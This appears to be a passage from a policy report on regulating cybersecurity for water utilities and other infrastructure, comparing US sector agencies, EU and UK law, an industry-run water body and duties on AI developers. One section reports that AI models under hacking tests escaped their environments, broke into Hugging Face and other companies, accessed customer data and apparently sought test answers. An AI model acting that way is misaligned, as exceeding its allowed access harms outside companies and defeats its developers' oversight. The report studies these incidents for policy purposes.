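In the new Congress, Capito will lose the chair of the committee that handles water. Sheldon Whitehouse, its senior Democrat, is in line to replace her and could give Schiff's bill its first hearing and vote. He also joined Capito in arguing that the water resources bill would help, so the committee may well combine grants with standards. From January, Democrats can also question the EPA and CISA about their preparations without passing legislation.

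Enacting a mandate is harder, because the bill would probably need 60 votes in the Senate and then President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. His administration has kept the TSA's pipeline orders, so it does not oppose every cyber mandate, but it has also withdrawn the FCC's telecom rules. Republican senators could support standards more easily if the water associations did, and the associations want the industry to write the standards.

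If Congress acted quickly and the bill became law in mid-2027, and the EPA took its usual two or three years to write the standards, they would be ready between mid-2029 and mid-2030, under the next president. Utilities would then need time to comply.

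## Whether existing sector agencies can govern AI risk

If Congress ordered federal water standards in 2027, they would help utilities withstand attackers who use AI, but would not affect how companies build, test and release AI models. American sector agencies have some power over operators' defences and almost none over AI developers.

Sector agencies also have some power over how operators themselves use AI. If a water utility lets software choose the chlorine dose, it still has to keep chlorine within the EPA's limit. The Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices that contain AI, and FERC's auditors have begun asking power companies about chatbots. Existing law works best where it regulates results, because it then applies whether a person or a program made the mistake.

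| What needs governing | Example | Who can make binding rules in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' defences | Keeping pump controls off the internet | FERC, the TSA and the Coast Guard in their sectors; for most water systems, only some states |
| Operators' own use of AI | An assistant that can read a grid company's network diagrams | The same agencies in part, and safety regulators where a bad result breaks an existing rule |
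| Developers' models | Testing a model that can hack | No sector agency; some states, such as California |

### What the agencies found when asked about AI

In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required sector agencies to assess the risks of AI in their sectors within 90 days and every year after that. Nine agencies sent the Department of Homeland Security 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for elections. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) checked them against six basic steps of a risk assessment, and none of them completed all six.

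| Step | Assessments that did it fully | What was missing from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the method | 15 of 17 | Two left out details such as their sources |
| List uses of AI in the sector | 17 | Nothing |
| Identify the risks | 0 | Nearly all left out how likely an event was |
| Measure the level of each risk | 0 | None combined likelihood with harm |
| List ways to reduce risk | 16 | One listed none |
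| Match those ways to particular risks | 0 | Seven did so in part, ten not at all |

Agencies need the missing likelihoods to set priorities. Suppose one AI tool has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 million of damage, and another has a 1 in 10 chance of causing $100,000. The expected losses are $50,000 and $10,000 a year, so the first tool deserves more attention. An agency couldn't tell how much more from the size of the harms alone, and it would choose the wrong tool if it looked only at frequency.

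The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline, the speed at which AI was changing and a lack of data. The Department of Homeland Security was also at fault, because its template, which most agencies followed, did not call for estimates of how likely the risks were or for remedies matched to them.

The sector agencies got the general threat right in their assessments. According to GAO, they consistently expected attackers to use AI to expand their existing methods, which is roughly what British and American authorities reported in the autumn of 2026. But the order asked about the use of AI within each sector, so the assessments were not meant to examine how developers test their models.

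The department issued a better template in August 2024, though it still did not fully cover likelihood. The department promised to fix this by 31 March 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, days before the second round of assessments was due. In February 2026 GAO still listed its recommendation as open, with a new completion date of 31 March 2027. The department said a White House review of infrastructure policy had paused the work.

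### What policy has asked of them since 2025

The Trump administration has mostly asked agencies to help operators obtain AI tools. Its main instruction, the 2 June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told CISA to help state authorities and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. It also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

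The order gives the EPA, FERC and the TSA no specific tasks. It does not require operators to install the fixes the clearinghouse distributes, or any regulator to check whether they have. A small town could therefore receive an urgent fix for its pump controller and ignore it, as some towns seem to have ignored the warnings before the July attacks.

The order sets up a voluntary scheme for developers. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under the order, nothing in this scheme authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Developers were already sharing information with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST, according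 to *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry*.

The White House left CISA, the agency that knows infrastructure operators best, out of the AI task force it announced in the autumn. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported experts' warnings that the group could struggle to work with those operators without CISA. The agency had just given itself a year to review its services while it rebuilds after staffing cuts, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*.

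### When models under test entered other companies

In the summer of 2026, AI models that developers were testing for hacking ability got out of their test environments and into outside companies' computers. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to California's later complaint, the intrusion involved about 700 AI agents and lasted two and a half days. Hugging Face said that the agents accessed five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for the answers to a test. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents at other companies.

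No sector agency had an obvious rule to enforce. CISA is the sector agency for information technology but cannot regulate software companies' security. If the agents had entered a critical pipeline instead, the pipeline company would have had to report the intrusion within 24 hours, but the TSA's directives would not have let the agency question the AI developer. Federal computer-crime law mostly punishes intentional break-ins, so it fits a criminal gang better than a company that lost control of a test.

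California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was the first to act in court. He opened an investigation in September, issued a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. He argued that the company's practices put the public and critical infrastructure at risk and so amount to a public nuisance (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The suit also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has found the same problem, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

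California is suing OpenAI under a law against unfair business practices and under public nuisance law, neither of which was written for AI. It wants court orders, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court counted each of the roughly 80 alleged losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total about $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count far more violations if it found that the company had misled many customers. The orders would probably matter more than the money, because a judge could supervise how OpenAI runs its tests.

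The complaint also shows how little an outsider can learn from voluntary disclosure. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents but had made only 27 public. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little beyond public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively, and no court has decided who is right.

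The European Union's AI Act is aimed at developers. By mid-October its AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, and lawyers disagreed about whether the act applied (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies can argue that these were laboratory tests, and the European Commission can answer that a test that reaches a stranger's servers takes place in real-world conditions. Formal investigations could open as early as December and lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

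Four proposals differ on who should handle these risks. Governments could rely on existing agencies, set one security baseline for all sectors, let industry write standards under supervision, or put duties on the companies that make AI and other software.

### Relying on the agencies that exist

The United States largely relies on existing sector agencies to govern AI risk, and the British government proposed the same approach in a March 2023 white paper. British regulators would apply five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, within their own fields. The principles would have no legal force at first, but ministers said they might later require regulators to take them into account.

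The argument for relying on existing agencies is that the danger of an AI tool depends on what it does. The same model is far more dangerous when it controls a valve at a water plant than when it drafts letters for a bank, and a water engineer is better placed than an AI specialist to see why. Existing agencies also have inspectors, legal powers and working relationships with operators, which a new AI regulator would need years to build.

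The record of cyber mandates supports relying on existing agencies to govern AI risk only in some sectors. FERC, the TSA and the Coast Guard have security laws behind them and can tighten their rules as attacks get faster. An agency that read a duty to control AI into an old safety law would risk losing that requirement, as the EPA and the FCC lost their cyber requirements.

The British approach had a similar gap. In February 2024 the government conceded that the most capable general-purpose models might fall between regulators' remits, and that their developers might eventually need binding rules. It offered regulators £10 million to improve their skills. The Labour government elected that July promised legislation for developers of the most powerful models, then postponed it.

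In an August 2026 report, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making AI a critical infrastructure sector, covering models, data centres and chips, with CISA in charge. The group argues that many sectors depend on a few models, so one attack could spread across all those sectors. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reported that the designation would give AI companies free federal services such as help after an attack.

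The designation would help protect AI companies from attackers but would do little to protect anyone from the companies' mistakes. It also would not, by itself, let CISA make rules for them. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicted a turf war over which department would lead.

### One security baseline for every sector

The Lieberman–Collins bill of 2012 originally proposed minimum security requirements, and President Biden's 2024 memorandum on infrastructure made them a national aim. The government could build on the voluntary list of basic measures that CISA already publishes for all sectors.

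The best argument for a common security baseline is that attackers exploit the same lapses across sectors, such as default passwords and remote access without a second proof of identity. A short list of measures would cover these gaps in sectors whose agency has no power to require them. It could also give companies with several regulators one definition of adequate security, if Congress required those regulators to accept it.

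But Congress has a poor record with cross-sector mandates. It rejected the 2012 bill, and the one cross-sector duty it has passed, incident reporting under CIRCIA, still had no final rule by December 2026. Biden's effort to set minimum requirements has also stalled, because the Trump administration paused his memorandum for review.

Somebody would also have to enforce the baseline. CISA is short of staff and has few inspectors, and sector agencies could do the job only if Congress gave each of them the power. To avoid the trouble the TSA had with its first protection order, the baseline would probably have to be short and let operators use substitutes for old equipment.

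### How Europe made cross-sector law

The European Union has gone furthest in setting a common baseline across sectors. Its NIS2 directive took effect in January 2023 and covers 18 sectors, including energy, transport, health, drinking water and waste water. The directive sets goals that each member state must write into its own law. Organizations must, among other things, handle incidents, secure their suppliers, train staff and use multi-factor authentication where appropriate. They must send an early warning of a serious incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The most important organizations face fines of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

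NIS2 gives European water regulators the explicit authority that the EPA lacked. They do not have to argue that "equipment" includes computers, because the law names drinking water and lists the security measures. Under the earlier system, each country chose its own essential operators, with inconsistent results. NIS2 automatically covers most medium-sized and large organizations in the listed sectors, much as NERC replaced companies' judgment with fixed thresholds.

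EU member states had until 17 October 2024 to adopt national laws implementing the NIS2 cybersecurity directive. The following month the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for not fully doing so, and in May 2025 it sent a second warning to 19. Germany's law took effect in December 2025, almost 14 months late. A European company could therefore have binding duties in one country and none yet in another under the same directive.

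The size threshold also leaves out most small operators. The directive usually covers only organizations with at least 50 staff, or with more than €10 million in both yearly turnover and assets. A waterworks the size of Braham's would normally be exempt. NIS2 did not end duplicate reports either, because data protection and finance have separate rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point where a company could file reports under several EU laws. It is too early to tell whether the directive has made operators harder to attack.

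The United Kingdom left the EU before NIS2 and is instead updating its 2018 regulations through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025. As introduced, the bill kept the existing sector regulators but strengthened the law they all enforce. It extended that law to data centres, companies that run other firms' computer systems, and suppliers whose failure could disrupt essential services. It also set 24-hour and 72-hour reporting deadlines and raised the maximum fine to the higher of £17 million and 4 percent of worldwide turnover.

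The 2018 regulations are a useful compromise between one baseline and separate agencies, since Parliament provides the authority and specialists inspect. But they would be hard to copy for American water systems. They cover only suppliers serving at least 200,000 people, which works in England and Wales because a few companies serve nearly everybody. The United States has about 49,500 community water systems, and the same threshold would exclude almost all of them.

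Neither NIS2 nor the British bill was designed to govern how developers build and test AI models. The EU needed a separate law, the AI Act, to do that.

### An industry-run body for water

American water associations want Congress to copy the electric grid's regulatory model, in which industry drafts standards and a federal agency approves them. In a 2021 report commissioned by the American Water Works Association, former Pentagon official Paul Stockton proposed a Water Risk and Resilience Organization. He argued that utilities will accept enforcement of rules they help write "because they are in on the takeoff", according to Industrial Cyber's *Regulations likely to improve cyber resilience of America’s water, wastewater systems*.

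Representative Rick Crawford, an Arkansas Republican, introduced a bill on this model in April 2024 and a new version, U.S. Congress' *H.R. 2594* (2025), a year later. It would work like this:

1. The EPA would have 270 days to write rules for choosing the organization. It would then certify one body that has experience of running water systems but is independent of them.
2. The organization would draft each requirement, with a schedule that could differ between utilities, and file it with the EPA.
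3. The EPA would have to approve any requirement that was "just, reasonable, and not unduly discriminatory or preferential". It could also order the organization to write one on a particular subject.
4. Each utility would certify its compliance every year, and the organization or an outside firm would check it at least every five years.
5. The organization could fine a utility up to $25,000 a day. The EPA could review the fine.

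Supporters include AWWA, AMWA and the association of private water companies, NAWC (2026). In November 2026 state utility commissioners passed a cybersecurity resolution that NAWC said matched its own proposals, including this one. Two of the groups that fought the EPA's approach in 2023 now back binding standards if utilities write them. This support is the proposal's main advantage, because industry opposition has helped stop nearly every earlier attempt.

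Their support could also produce weak rules. FERC must give NERC's technical judgment "due weight", but the bill says the EPA "shall defer" to the new organization on the content of its requirements. If the EPA sent a requirement back and the organization refused to change it, the EPA could only approve it or negotiate. Courts have generally let private bodies help write federal rules as long as a public agency stays in control, so this clause could give a reluctant utility grounds to sue. Congress could fix this by letting the EPA reject a requirement outright.

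A bigger problem is that the bill applies only to water and sewage systems that serve 3,300 people or more. By the Congressional Research Service's figures, that leaves out about 40,000 community water systems, including Braham's. The threshold is reasonable if the aim is to protect the most people, but the summer's attackers also hit small towns.

Money would be short even for the systems the bill covers. Checking some 9,400 drinking-water systems every five years means about 1,900 visits a year, not counting sewage plants. The bill authorizes $10 million in total. Even if the organization spent all of it on the first year's visits, it would have roughly $5,300 for each, so it would soon depend on fees. Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 7922 Introduced* (2024) objected to the earlier version because small municipal systems would pay such fees on top of the cost of the new security measures.

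Small water systems often don't join WaterISAC, even though membership is cheap. Scott Dewhirst of Fairfax Water, a large Virginia utility, told senators that it charges the smallest systems as little as $125 a year. Yet only about 680 water and wastewater systems, roughly 1 percent of the total, are members (Dewhirst (2026), in *Identifying and Addressing Cybersecurity Challenges to Protect America's Water Infrastructure*). He blamed a lack of staff as well as money, and asked Congress to fund any new requirement.

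Water utilities may also be less willing than power companies to propose strict standards. Power companies want their neighbours bound by rules mainly because an attack on one company can affect others, whereas an attack on one water system rarely affects the next.

State regulators also want a role in any scheme. Cathy Tucker-Vogel of Kansas, speaking for the state drinking-water administrators, told a House committee that assessments must come with corrective action and funding for both (Tucker-Vogel (2024), in *Ensuring The Cybersecurity Of America’s Drinking Water Systems*). The Crawford bill lets states make their own rules if they don't conflict with the organization's, but it provides no grants. The Water Cyber Shield Act covers small systems and authorizes far more money, but most of the industry would probably prefer to write its own rules.

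As of December 2026, neither House committee responsible for the Crawford bill appeared to have advanced it. An industry body could set rules for how water utilities use AI, but it would have no power over the companies that supply the AI.

### Duties on AI developers and software makers

The Biden administration argued in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy that software makers should bear more responsibility for insecure products, since they can prevent flaws more cheaply than their customers. If a manufacturer stops shipping controllers with a shared factory password, the towns that buy them don't have to remember to change it. Fixing the same problem through operators requires reaching thousands of utilities, some with one part-time employee.

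Europe has started to require by law that manufacturers make their products more secure. Since April 2024 Britain has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices that connect to the internet, though not on industrial equipment. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers a much wider range of hardware and software. Since September 2026 it has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting, and from December 2027 they must also sell products with secure default settings and supply security updates. American utilities may benefit if manufacturers sell the same controller everywhere.

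These laws improve security slowly, because a pump controller may stay in service for 20 years. They also can't stop a contractor from connecting a well-designed controller to an exposed modem, so the operator still needs duties of its own.

For AI developers, comparable duties might include isolating dangerous tests from the internet, reporting losses of control and assessing a model's hacking ability before release. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law about industrial supplies, to make developers of very large models report their safety tests to the federal government. Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, ending the requirement.

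The Trump administration argues that burdensome regulation would slow American companies. Another, practical objection is that duties on American developers would not bind a foreign company that publishes its model for anyone to download. The attack kits that spread in the autumn of 2026 ran partly on cheap open models, so rules for American labs would probably have prevented only some of those attacks. The rules would have applied directly to the summer's test incidents, where the developer controlled the test.

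Voluntary cooperation has the same weakness here as in the old pipeline programme, because Trump's June order lets developers decide whether to show the government a model. Leading developers have reasons to take part, including avoiding regulation, but a company that is behind its rivals or has had an embarrassing accident has a reason not to.

The survival of other cyber mandates suggests that a duty on developers would need an act of Congress that explicitly covers AI, gives one agency the power to inspect, and does not expire. Detailed rules about test methods would become outdated even faster than the TSA's 2021 measures. Congress could instead require results, such as keeping a test from reaching outside systems, and let inspectors judge the methods.

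### Few rich developers and many poor utilities

The history of cyber mandates is only a partial guide to regulating AI developers. Much of the resistance to cybersecurity rules for water systems comes from the cost to small towns. That objection barely applies to companies that spend billions of dollars on computing, and Congress would not need to offer them grants.

Inspecting AI developers would also be far easier than inspecting water systems. A regulator with 50 specialists, each visiting 100 water systems a year, would need about ten years to see every community water system once. The same 50 people could work full time at the handful of companies that build the most advanced models.

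In other ways, AI would be harder to regulate than water. The basic precautions for a waterworks are well known, but there is no equally settled list for making a powerful AI model safe. Isolating tests from the internet would be an obvious first item. Models also change within months, and the people who understand them best mostly work for the developers. An AI regulator would depend on a few companies for much of what it knew, while a water regulator can learn from thousands of utilities.

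AI developers' wealth would also help them sue, lobby and hire away the regulator's staff. And one mistake could do much wider damage, because a flaw in a popular model could affect power companies, hospitals and banks on the same day, while an attack on a town's waterworks usually affects only that town. A few well-resourced inspectors overseeing developers could therefore prevent more harm than the same number spread across the sectors. Developers could pay for the inspectors through fees, whereas small water systems could afford such fees only by spending less on pipes and pumps.
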